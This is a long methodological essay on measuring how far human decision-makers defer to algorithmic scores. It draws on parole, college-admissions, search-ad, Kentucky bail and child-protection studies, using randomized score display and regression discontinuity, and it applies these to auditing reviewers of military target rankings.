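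The screening results do not show which way target reviewers would drift. Marking a mammogram as suspicious leads to more tests, while approving a nomination may lead to a strike. Pace may matter too. Screening readers can look at still images for as long as they like, whereas the wartime radar operators had to catch brief signals. In a small study of 22 airport baggage screeners, which used planted test images, detection worsened over time mainly when the workload was high. A reviewer with a few seconds per nomination may be more like the radar operators than the screening readers.

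### Parole decisions before and after meals

The best-known claim about time on task comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 Israeli parole rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% to nearly zero during each session and returned to about 65% after each break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges get mentally tired and fall back on the easier decision of leaving things as they are.

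This effect is much larger than the one in breast screening, and it depends partly on the last few cases in each session. In the paper's supplement, the fall is about 45 points instead of 65 when the graph includes only the first 80% of each session.

Danziger and colleagues argued that the order of the hearings, though not randomized, was effectively arbitrary because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The seriousness of the crime and the prisoner's record varied little with position in the order.

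Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in the same year that the order was not random. According to Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), they interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole. The original authors replied that the decline remained after they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner points out that they did not say whether it was still as large.

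Glöckner also showed that a decline in the favorable rate could appear even if cases came in random order and the judge decided each on its merits. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, and unfavorable ones took 5.2. Suppose a judge has about an hour before a break and avoids starting cases that look too long to finish. With five minutes left, 12% of the favorable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favorable, they would make up about 13% of the cases that fit. The postponed long cases would then come first in the next session and raise the favorable rate there.

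In the simulation this produced a steep fall within each session, though the fall started from about 45% rather than 65%. It requires the judge to roughly anticipate how long the next case will take, which the original authors say was not possible. Without this, the fall was only about 15 points, and it came partly from the original authors' decision to drop the last 5% of cases in each session from their graph. Glöckner accepts that the simulation cannot explain everything, such as the high favorable rate at the start of the day, and that order may still have a real effect.

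In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), including two of the original authors, analyzed new data on 804 rulings from the same parole system, mostly from 2005 and 2006. They found a weaker decline in the parole rate, from about 60% to 30%. Prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, but the other characteristics they checked were balanced. With lawyer presence and other characteristics held fixed, each later place in the session lowered the chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and concluded that judges' time management was not the main cause of the decline.

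Some effect of order on parole therefore seems likely, but it is probably much smaller than the original graph suggests. It is still unclear how the order of hearings was set. The 2011 paper attributes it to the lawyers' arrival times, while Meier and colleagues cite officials who said that the prison service set it at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers were late. In the later data only about 40% of prisoners had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times cannot have set the whole order. The English researchers avoided this problem by using software that randomly assigned the reading direction and recorded it.

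## College applications shown one of two algorithmic scores

Unlike the readers in the English screening trial, who had no machine score, admissions officers at a highly selective US university in 2022 saw one of two machine scores for each applicant, selected by chance. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) used 19,545 of these applications to test whether a better score made officers more likely to admit the same applicant.

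### Two models and a random draw

The university used to organize applications for reading using standardized test scores. When it made the tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, it needed another way to direct admissions officers' attention. The researchers trained models to predict, from grades, courses, essays, activities and personal details, whether officers would admit an applicant. Officers saw the prediction as a decile from 1 to 10, with 10 for the tenth of applicants most likely to get in. They could use it to decide which files to read first, but people reviewed every application, and the university did not admit or eliminate anyone based on the score alone.

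Model 1 was trained on decisions from 2020–21, and Model 2 on decisions from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. On past applications not used in training, Model 1 scored a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 86.9% of the time, and Model 2 did so 87.8% of the time. This is a common measure of accuracy.

Despite this, the two models put 73.2% of applicants in different deciles. They disagreed least about applicants with very high or very low scores and most about those in the middle. Researchers call such disagreement between equally good models *predictive multiplicity*. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes it in medicine too.

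For each application, the officers saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random with equal probability. They did not know which model produced the score.

A single model would not have been enough. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) point out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that if a model always gives the same file the same score, the effect of the score can't be separated from the effect of the file. One solution is randomness in the predictions, which can come from choosing at random between two models.

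### Estimating the effect of a better score

Let H_i be the higher of applicant i's two scores and L_i the lower. Let Y_i(s) be 1 if officers would admit the applicant after seeing score s, and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues define *algorithmic sensitivity* as the average, over all applicants with two different scores, of

Y_i(H_i) − Y_i(L_i).

This is the rank effect with a displayed score instead of a rank, and it covers only the pairs of scores that the two models happened to produce.

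The draw picks which model's score officers see, so whether they see the higher score also depends on which model scored the applicant higher. The researchers therefore split the 14,305 disagreements by which model gave the higher score and compared admission rates within each group.

| | Higher score shown | Lower score shown | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 scored higher (7,166 applicants) | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 |
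| Model 2 scored higher (7,139 applicants) | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 |

They then weighted each difference by the group's share of the disagreements:

0.501 × 0.29 + 0.499 × 0.56 = 0.42.

Showing the better score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33.

The 5,240 applicants with the same score from both models provide a check. Officers saw the same number whichever model the draw picked, so the draw should not have affected these applicants' chances of admission. Admission rates for those assigned to each model differed by 0.34 points, less than half the standard error of 0.79.

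If reviewers are equally likely to see either ranker's score, analyzing the nominations separately by which ranker scores them higher hardly changes the estimated effect. It matters if an organization shows its established ranker's score most of the time. Suppose two target rankers disagree on 2,000 nominations. Ranker A scores 1,000 of them higher (group A), and ranker B scores the other 1,000 higher (group B). Reviewers approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, whatever score they see. If reviewers see A's score 90% of the time, the nominations shown with their higher score are 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and reviewers approve 58% of them. Those shown with their lower score are 100 from group A and 900 from group B, and reviewers approve 42%. Comparing these two approval rates gives a false effect of 16 points, while the same comparison within group A or group B gives the correct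 difference of zero.

### A steep gradient and a small effect

In the university's records, the admission rate rose steadily with the displayed score, in the same way for both models. Among applicants the models disagreed on, officers admitted roughly 9% of those with a 9 or 10 from at least one model and 2.5% of the rest. But random changes in the score shown for the same applicant moved the admission rate by less than half a percentage point, so someone with only the records could easily overestimate how much officers followed the score.

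In an earlier paper, *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) trained a similar model on decisions from 2019–20 and tested it on 2,650 other applications from the same year. Officers had admitted about 19% of the 1,509 applicants the model scored highest and about 2% of the others. The score cannot have caused this difference, because officers had decided all of these applications before the model existed.

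That gradient shows only that the model had learned to predict officers' decisions. Any working ranker trained on past approvals will produce a similar gradient, so a targeting organization that trains its ranker this way should expect approvals to rise steeply with rank even if reviewers never look at the rank.

### How much the null result rules out

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so the estimate cannot be distinguished from zero. This *null result* does not rule out an effect, but Lee and colleagues conclude that effects larger than roughly one point in either direction are unlikely.

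Officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point, the top of the interval, would be a relative increase of about a quarter. If the effect were that large, around one in five of the applicants admitted with the higher score showing would have been admitted only because the draw assigned them that score.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends a more explicit way to argue that an effect is negligible. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data reject effects at least that large in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the result narrowly passes this test if the smallest effect that matters in admissions is one percentage point, but clearly fails if it is half a point. An auditor who chose the threshold after seeing the estimate could get either answer, so the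 organization has to decide beforehand how much machine influence it would tolerate.

The estimate also describes a change to one applicant's score while the others stay the same. Raising every applicant's score would not create more places at a university. Lee and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the example that admitting one cellist makes the orchestra less likely to need another. Approvals in a target queue may similarly compete for aircraft or weapons.

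### Searching the subgroups

If officers were following the score, a bigger gap between the two scores should have had a bigger effect. Lee and colleagues therefore split the disagreements into twelve subgroups by the size of the gap and which model scored higher. Three subgroups had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Model 1 placed 1,099 applicants three deciles higher than Model 2 did. Officers admitted 5.31% of these applicants when they saw Model 1's score and 1.57% when they saw Model 2's, so the admission rate was 3.7 points higher with the better score. This difference has the lowest p-value, 0.001. The paper lists the effect as −3.7 points in the same row as these rates, which appears to be a sign error.

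The signs look reversed in all six subgroups where Model 1 scored higher. The six effects as printed average about −0.2 points, but the paper's total for the same applicants is +0.3. Reversing the signs gives an average of +0.2, and the small remaining difference is probably due to a few applicants with even larger gaps. The main estimate of 0.42 has the right sign.

The table gives the effect of showing the higher score, in percentage points, with the signs that follow from the admission rates.

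| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Model 1 scored higher | Model 2 scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 |
| 5 | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 |

Testing twelve subgroups gives a 46% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the score has no effect on anyone. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.004. Two of the three significant results don't meet that threshold (−4.7 at a gap of five and +3.7 at a gap of four, both where Model 2 scored higher). The third, with a p-value of 0.001, meets it, so the number of tests is not enough reason to dismiss that result.

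The results at gaps of four and five deciles are a better reason to doubt the result at three. If officers favored applicants whose displayed score was three deciles above their other score, they should not have disfavored those whose displayed score was four or five deciles above it. The results for large gaps also depend on very few people. At a gap of five, officers admitted about 12 applicants, one shown with the higher score and 11 with the lower.

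One possible explanation for the whole pattern is that officers give some credit for a moderately generous score but become suspicious when a score is far out of line with the file. Nobody predicted this before seeing the numbers, so the same data can't confirm it. The university could test it on another year's applications, with a single comparison chosen in advance.

The reversed signs matter more in a second check. Most disagreements between the models concern applicants with middling scores, who rarely get in, so a higher score can't help them much. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 3,561 applicants with different scores and a 9 or 10 from at least one model. They report an average effect of −0.5 points and significant effects in opposite directions in two subgroups. The admission rates imply an average effect of about +0.5 points, and in both subgroups applicants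 were admitted more often when the higher score was shown.

This average is still indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error of about 2 points. But officers admitted only about 9% of these applicants, so a relative increase of about a quarter is possible here too. There is good evidence against a large effect, but the case for no effect at all is a little weaker than the paper suggests.

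### Choosing between defensible rankers

An auditor could measure the same thing by randomly raising or lowering scores by a few deciles, but officers would then see scores the university had reason to think were wrong, which would disadvantage some applicants. With two models, every score officers saw was a real prediction that the university could reasonably have used for everyone. Model 2 did slightly better on past data, but it was trained on older data and might have been out of date by 2022, so neither model was clearly better.

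The random draw may not have added any unfairness. If officers respond to the score, a university that uses one model for everybody also arbitrarily disadvantages the applicants whom the other model would have scored higher, and the draw changes which applicants are disadvantaged.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an applicant whose file showed the less favorable score bore a real consequence. The choice of model also affected groups differently, since Model 2 scored applicants from underrepresented minorities, and those who were the first in their family to attend college, about half a decile higher on average. The estimated effect of a better score was indistinguishable from zero in every group examined. For underrepresented minorities, however, the estimate was +1.6 points with a standard error of 1.2, which does not rule out a sizable effect.

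A targeting organization could use the same design by running two rankers on every nomination, storing both scores and showing one at random. If it has changed rankers in the past, its records may already allow a similar comparison, but they are harder to interpret because the scores weren't assigned at random. The estimate would be valid even if one ranker were much worse than the other, but the experiment is easier to justify if their accuracy is similar.

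Showing that two target rankers are similarly accurate may be difficult. For college applications, accuracy meant predicting admissions officers' past decisions. Two target rankers that do equally well on the same kind of test are equally good at imitating reviewers, but may not be equally good at finding lawful targets.

Small tests can also make models look more alike than they are. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a laboratory study of AI advice, participants received predictions from models drawn at random from a set of 30 to 36 that had each got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right. Many rankers are easy to produce this way, but with only 50 cases, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

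A more serious objection to using the design for targets is that it hides disagreement between the models. When two good models disagree about a case, that suggests the case is uncertain. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* recommends combining several models and referring cases to human experts when the models disagree. In the admissions experiment, the experts saw one score and did not learn the other. Hiding a disagreement about a possible military target from the person who has to approve it would be much harder to defend.

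An organization could avoid this by having the reviewer enter a provisional decision with one score showing, then revealing both scores before the decision takes effect. The audit would use only the provisional decisions. But reviewers who know they will get a second look may take less care over the first, so the audit might overstate how much they normally depend on the score.

### From applications to targets

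Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the null result, with different implications for other settings. Officers may give the score little weight, or they may give it considerable weight but treat a difference of a decile or two as noise. In the second case, they could still treat a 9 much more favorably than a 2. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the two models rarely disagreed by that much; only 55 applicants had scores more than six deciles apart.

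Admissions officers also had good reasons not to rely on the score. They read recommendation letters and school reports that the models were not given, and they wanted a varied class, not just the applicants with the highest individual merit. A target reviewer may have little information beyond the image that the ranker has already scored.

The admissions staff also had more time, though the difference is easy to exaggerate. In 2019–20 the university's main round of reviews took about three months, and staff went through the applications repeatedly as they filled the class. Each file may still have received little time. At another college, the admissions committee spent about two minutes on each application, according to GBH's *What the People Who Read Your College Application Really Think* (2016). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) recounts allegations by Israeli intelligence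 sources that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, a targeting program used in Gaza, but notes that accounts of the practice differ. The chance to reconsider may matter more than the minutes, because an admissions officer swayed by a score can change the decision later in the round, while a strike can't be reversed.

The university did not use the score as a cutoff at any stage, so a low score could not keep a file from being read. The trade publication Tech Brew describes Maven as producing a prioritized list of targets that goes to a commander. If that is accurate, commanders might skip low-ranked targets, and the admissions result is not evidence of whether they do.

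An experiment closer to targeting found much greater dependence on the machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a quick series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. Participants then had to remember how one of the images had been marked, and a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed.

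The robot's advice was random, so its quality cannot explain why people followed it. But Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real target identification, and the conditions encouraged people to defer to the robot. Participants saw each marked image for less than a second and were not told whether their earlier answers were right. They also could not look at an image again, whereas admissions officers could reread an applicant's file.

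Asking people about a machine adviser is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, many participants said they did not trust a robot adviser's moral judgment, and none described following it blindly. They may have been right, but people often don't know what has influenced them.

Holbrook and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before the robot responded. Among participants the robot disagreed with, those who then changed their answer had given an average rating of 49, compared with 66 for those who kept it. This fits the prediction that a machine's assessment matters most for borderline nominations.

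## Kentucky bail decisions on either side of a risk cutoff

When two items have almost the same score and a cutoff falls between them, small accidents largely decide which one lands above it. Records therefore sometimes contain something close to a random draw, even though nobody randomized anything. Researchers call comparing such near-ties *regression discontinuity*. It suits an audit because many organizations use cutoffs, while few shuffle what they rank.

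### Search ads that nearly tied

Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, used near-ties to measure how an ad's position on Google affects how many people click on it. Google auctions the positions and ranks ads by *AdRank*, which is the advertiser's bid per click multiplied by a quality score. The score depends mainly on how often Google expects people to click on the ad. Appealing ads therefore tend to be near the top, which creates the same confounding as in Expedia's hotel lists. An advertiser can't remove this confounding by randomizing its own bids, because its rivals' bids also affect its position.

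*Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising*, a patent application by the same researchers (Kalyanam and Narayanan, 2013), explains the design. For each ad, they subtracted the AdRank of the ad next to it in the list from its own. The gap is positive for the ad that won the higher position and negative for the one that lost. They kept only ads with a gap close to zero. Advertisers don't see their rivals' AdRanks, so they can't arrange to win narrowly. Researchers usually can't see them either, but here one retailer had bought three of its competitors, and the data came from a period when all four still bid independently.

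Two ads with the same AdRank may not be equally appealing, since a $2 bid with a quality score of 3 ties with a $1 bid with a quality score of 6. Kalyanam and Narayanan therefore compared each ad's click rate with the same advertiser's average for the same search phrase, targeting option and day of the week.

Zimmerman (2015), in *Sridhar Narayanan*, an article from Stanford's business school, reports that comparing near-ties gave much smaller position effects than simply comparing click rates, sometimes only a third or a quarter of the size. Moving from seventh place to sixth brought 19.5% more clicks, and moving from sixth to fifth brought 16.7% more, but moving from eighth to seventh or from third to second had no effect. The pattern seems to depend on page layout, such as where people have to start scrolling. An auditor who assumed that every place in a queue has the same effect could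 miss similar differences.

These figures make the size of the bias look more certain than it is. The patent application reports an earlier analysis in which simple comparisons underestimated position effects.

### Running variable, cutoff and bandwidth

Every regression discontinuity study has a *running variable*, the underlying score that decides which items get different treatment, and a *cutoff*, the value at which the treatment changes. For the search ads, the running variable was the gap in AdRank and the cutoff was zero. The estimate is the jump in the outcome at the cutoff:

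jump = (average outcome just above the cutoff) − (average outcome just below it).

Few items lie exactly at the cutoff, so researchers use those within some distance of it, called the *bandwidth*. A wide bandwidth can overstate the cutoff's effect because better items usually have higher scores. Suppose the approval rate rises by 0.2 percentage points with each unit of score, and crossing the cutoff adds 2 points. If the auditor averages all items within 10 units on each side, the two groups are 10 units apart on average, and their approval rates differ by 4 points, twice the true effect. With a bandwidth of 2 units, the difference is 2.4 points.

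Researchers usually reduce this error further by fitting a line on each side:

Y = a + b(X − c) + J × T + d × T × (X − c).

Here Y is the outcome, X is the running variable, c is the cutoff, and T is 1 for items at or above the cutoff and 0 for the rest. The slope is b below the cutoff and b + d above it, and J is the jump between the two lines at the cutoff. In the example, J would be 2 points at either bandwidth. Real relationships are rarely perfectly straight, so a narrower bandwidth is still safer, but it leaves fewer items and a noisier estimate. Kalyanam and Narayanan suggest starting with a small bandwidth and checking whether others give similar answers.

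The method assumes that merit changes smoothly at the cutoff, meaning that the average outcome would not jump there if every item got the same treatment. Nobody can test this directly, because the record never shows what would have happened to an item on the other side of the cutoff. But as *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (2026) explains, researchers usually rely on a slightly stronger assumption that has two testable consequences. The items' other characteristics should not jump at the cutoff, and neither should the number of items.

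### Kentucky's points and levels

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a cutoff between two levels of risk. After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer, a court employee, interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions meant to predict whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high.

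The officer then phoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but did not give the number of points.

Starting June 8, 2011, a new state law required officers to report the risk level during these calls; reporting it had been optional. Low and moderate levels now came with a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail, while high-risk cases had no recommendation. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

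The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and it set the cutoff much higher than judges' past decisions implied. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching that practice would have applied only to risk totals below 4.

The study covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist did not change. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, which could have changed the mix of cases reaching judges. Albright therefore left those offenses out of both periods.

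### The jump at 14 points

Among defendants with 14 points, judges released 16% without money bail after the law took effect. Crossing the line from high to moderate risk raised that rate by 12.7 percentage points, or about 80%. Two things besides the recommendation changed at the line, so the recommendation may not account for the whole increase.

Defendants just below the cutoff differed from those just above it in two ways. The judge heard that their risk was "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had a prior felony conviction (about 40%, compared with about 60%).

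A checklist can easily produce this kind of jump. Someone with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), misdemeanor convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) has 13 points. Someone who also has a felony conviction has 14. A judge might reasonably treat these two people differently even without hearing their risk levels.

Albright's solution was to look at the same cutoff before June 2011. Officers could already report the levels then, and the jump in felony convictions was nearly identical, but there was no recommendation. The jump in lenient decisions was 6.5 points. Subtracting it from the later jump leaves

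12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points,

an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate at 14 points. This method is called *differences-in-discontinuities*. It doesn't require that nothing else changes at the cutoff, only that the effect of everything else stays the same over time.

That condition can also fail. For instance, judges might have started giving felony convictions more weight after the law passed, even though the distribution of convictions stayed the same. *Difference-in-Discontinuities* (Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki, 2024) formalizes the method's assumptions and develops ways to check how far an estimate depends on them. In its reanalysis of an influential study of government budget rules, most of the study's conclusions held up even if other influences changed over time.

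The earlier period in Kentucky also lasted less than three months, compared with two years for the later one, so its 6.5-point jump is much less precise than the later 12.7-point jump.

### How often judges had already used the levels

Because the law made reporting the level mandatory, some judges may have heard it for the first time in June 2011. If so, part of the 6.2 points could come from the level rather than the recommendation.

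The state's data do not include what officers told judges, so Albright estimated this from the other cutoff, between low and moderate risk. The risk level changes at that cutoff but the recommendation does not, because neither level had a recommendation before the law and both had the same one after it.

| Jump in lenient decisions, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Change |
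|---|---|---|---|
| Low–moderate cutoff | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate–high cutoff | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

If every judge heard the level after the law, and the same label had the same effect whenever a judge heard it, then the smaller jump beforehand reflects the cases in which judges did not use it. The share of cases in which they did use it is

ω = 7.9 / 9.9 = 0.80.

Let R be the effect of the recommendation at the moderate–high cutoff, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F the effect of the difference in felony convictions. Then

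after the law: R + L + F = 12.7

before the law: ωL + F = 6.5.

Subtracting gives R = 6.2 − (1 − ω)L, or 6.2 − 0.2L. L and F cannot be estimated separately from these data, but neither should make judges stricter toward defendants below the cutoff, so both should be at least zero. L is therefore at most 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points. R is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions by roughly 30–40% in cases near the cutoff.

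This range accounts for L being unknown, but it assumes the four jumps and the 80% are exact. The lower end changes quite a lot when the calculation is repeated with values other than 80%.

| Share of cases in which judges used the level before the law | Lowest possible effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2 points |
| 80% | 4.6 points |
| 60% | 1.9 points |
| 50% | about zero |

The lowest values are pessimistic because they assume the extra felony convictions made no difference to judges. Still, the 80% estimate depends on another jump from the same short period, and it comes from defendants with about 5 or 6 points, not 13 or 14.

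Albright reports a separate check that avoids this problem. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanor charge and a defendant with no risk points. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so hearing the word "low" should have added almost nothing. After the law, lenient decisions for this group rose from 66% by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases. Other parts of the roughly 150-page law could have contributed, but such a large increase in such clear cases makes it hard to attribute the whole change to judges learning the risk level.

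The table also shows that labels affect decisions even without a recommendation. At the low–moderate cutoff, hearing "low" instead of "moderate" appears to have raised the share of lenient decisions by almost 10 percentage points, provided that defendants with scores of 5 and 6 were otherwise similar. An organization that removed recommended actions from its software but kept the tier labels might therefore remove only part of the machine's influence.

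### Blame for a lenient decision

Albright explains the effect of the recommendation with a model of what judges stand to lose. A judge in the model requires money bail if

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention.

The left side is the judge's expected loss from releasing the defendant without money bail. The loss from misconduct is mostly blame, since a judge looks bad if someone released this way commits a crime. The right side is the expected loss from requiring money bail, which may keep the defendant in jail.

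Suppose the chance of misconduct is 30% and the judge gives it a weight of 4, while the chance of detention is 50% and its weight is 2. Multiplying each chance by its weight gives 1.2 for misconduct and 1 for detention, so the judge requires money. If the legislature has recommended release, it takes some of the blame when things go wrong, and the judge's weight on misconduct might fall to 3. Misconduct then comes to 0.9, and the judge releases the defendant without requiring money, even though the judge's estimate of the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

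If recommendations affected judges only by giving them information about risk, this one should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. The increase therefore fits the liability model better. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) quotes Albright, who works at the bank, as saying that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

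But the study did not measure blame, and judges may have followed the recommendation for other reasons. They may have taken it as guidance on how much risk the state would now accept, and followed it out of respect for the legislature. Having to give a reason may have discouraged a few overrides, but the requirement was so light that it probably explains little.

What an organization should do about a large effect depends on the explanation. If target reviewers approve recommended strikes because they expect less blame for agreeing with the software than for overruling it, teaching them about the software's error rate may not help much, but changing who is held responsible for a mistaken approval might.

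### A recommendation to detain

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a recommendation in the opposite direction. In a large mid-Atlantic city, bail judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for being arrested again. A 6 on the second score triggered a recommendation to detain. In 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

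This jump is good evidence that judges responded to the report, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation. The displayed score also changed from 5 to 6 at the cutoff, and the algorithm made recommendations throughout the period, so the researchers couldn't subtract the jump that the score alone produced before there were recommendations. Pretrial officers could also recommend overriding the algorithm, which they did in about 8% of cases, nearly always to ask for detention. Some defendants below the cutoff therefore also had a recommendation to detain, which would tend to make the jump smaller.

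Even so, the jump is much more informative than the overall release rates. Judges released 88% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 54% of the others, a gap of 34 percentage points. The recommendation may have had a larger effect on defendants far from the cutoff, but much of the gap probably reflects differences between the two groups, such as their criminal records.

The judges released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and they overrode it in 18% of all cases. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges made worse predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points compared with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. So although a jump at a cutoff is evidence that people depend on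 a machine, most of these judges would have made fewer mistakes if they had depended on it more.

### Threats at a tier boundary

A target queue divided into priority tiers would also have cutoffs, and an auditor could look for a jump in approvals at each one. Four problems could make this comparison unreliable.

Scores may be too coarse. Kentucky's totals are whole numbers, so no defendant falls between 13 and 14 points, and the fitted lines have to extend across that gap. If merit changes a lot from one point to the next, some of that change can be counted as part of the jump. Finer scores are the best remedy. An organization that stores only the tiers can't use the method. Kentucky's data included the risk levels but not the point totals, so Albright had to reconstruct the totals from the checklist answers.

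If only a coarse score is available, an auditor can treat items in a small window around the cutoff as if they were randomly assigned to either side. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a checklist for evaluating studies, notes that researchers often do this with scores that take only a few values. They can choose the window by checking that items on both sides have similar characteristics. Defendants with 13 and 14 points would fail this check because their felony convictions differ.

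Officers could also have moved scores across the cutoff. A Kentucky defendant got 2 points for not having a verified local address. An officer who felt sorry for someone with 14 points could have made extra calls to verify the address, lowering the total to 12 and triggering the recommendation. There is no evidence that officers did this, but if they did, the defendants just below the cutoff would include people who had made a good impression, and judges might have been more lenient with them anyway.

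The usual check is to count the items on each side of the cutoff. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) explains that if the number of items doesn't jump at the cutoff, about half of those very close to it should be on each side. If 65 of the nearest 100 are on the favorable side, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 200 tries. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) recommends repeating the count in windows of several sizes, because there is no clear rule for choosing one. More elaborate tests estimate the density of items on each side. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) gives an example with parties that narrowly won or lost local elections. The test's p-value was 0.94, so there was no sign that parties could arrange to win close races.

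If officers push as many cases up as down, the counts on each side of the cutoff stay even while the two groups become less alike, so an auditor should also compare the items' characteristics. A checklist also produces uneven counts without any cheating, because some totals can arise in more ways than others. In that case, it is more useful to check whether the counts changed when the cutoff began to matter. This check is especially important for differences-in-discontinuities, because officers had more reason to nudge scores once the levels came with a recommendation, and subtracting the earlier jump would not remove the effect of nudging that began afterward. In Kentucky, the stable jump in felony convictions is mildly reassuring.

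Several things may change at the same cutoff, as they did in both bail studies. Albright mentions research on US immigration detention in which release rates halved after the agency removed its release recommendations, but the agency had also changed its risk predictions, so nobody can tell which change mattered. In a target queue, moving from medium to high priority might change the label, screen color, list position and default action at once. Child protection agencies that attach default recommendations to high risk scores have the same problem.

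The auditor should start by listing everything that changes at the cutoff, then look for an earlier period or another cutoff where only some of those things change. An organization that expects an audit can make this easier by putting the changes at different scores. If the label changes at 70 and the recommended action at 80, the auditor can measure the effect of each separately.

Tiers may also depend on several scores, so that the boundary is a line or a surface instead of a single point. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, handle this by rerunning the algorithm on many slightly altered versions of each item. If only some versions get the recommendation, the item is close to the boundary and belongs in the comparison. The auditor compares items that have about the same share of recommended versions, such as 30%. This works even for complicated machine-learning models,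 but the auditor needs a working copy of the exact model that made the recommendation.

Finally, the jump applies only to items near the cutoff, which may not be close calls for the reviewer. At 14 points, Kentucky judges required money bail in about five of six cases, so most judges were not torn over them. Albright therefore also compared the change in lenient decisions at each score with the change among high-risk cases. Lenient decisions rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13, so the law's effect wasn't confined to the cutoff. At a score of 13, the estimate was 10.1 percentage points, higher than the 6.2 from differences-in-discontinuities, perhaps because of sampling error or because the two methods use different comparison groups. The broader comparison also includes any effect of judges newly hearing the risk level.

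This method can completely miss dependence on the score itself. Kentucky judges heard only the risk level, so the machine's assessment could affect them only through a change in level at a cutoff. Reviewers who see the exact score may trust a 79 slightly less than an 80 and much less than a 95. Their approval rate would then rise with the score without jumping at any tier boundary, even if they never looked at the evidence.

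## Faulty and withheld risk scores in child protection

A cutoff comparison like the one in Kentucky can miss a reviewer who responds to the exact score. An auditor can look for that response if the software sometimes shows the wrong score or no score. Both have happened in US child protection agencies.

### The Allegheny tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for people who suspect that a child is being abused or neglected. Some allegations require an investigation by law. For the rest, hotline staff decide whether to investigate the report, known as a referral. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them decide by scoring each referral from 1 to 20.

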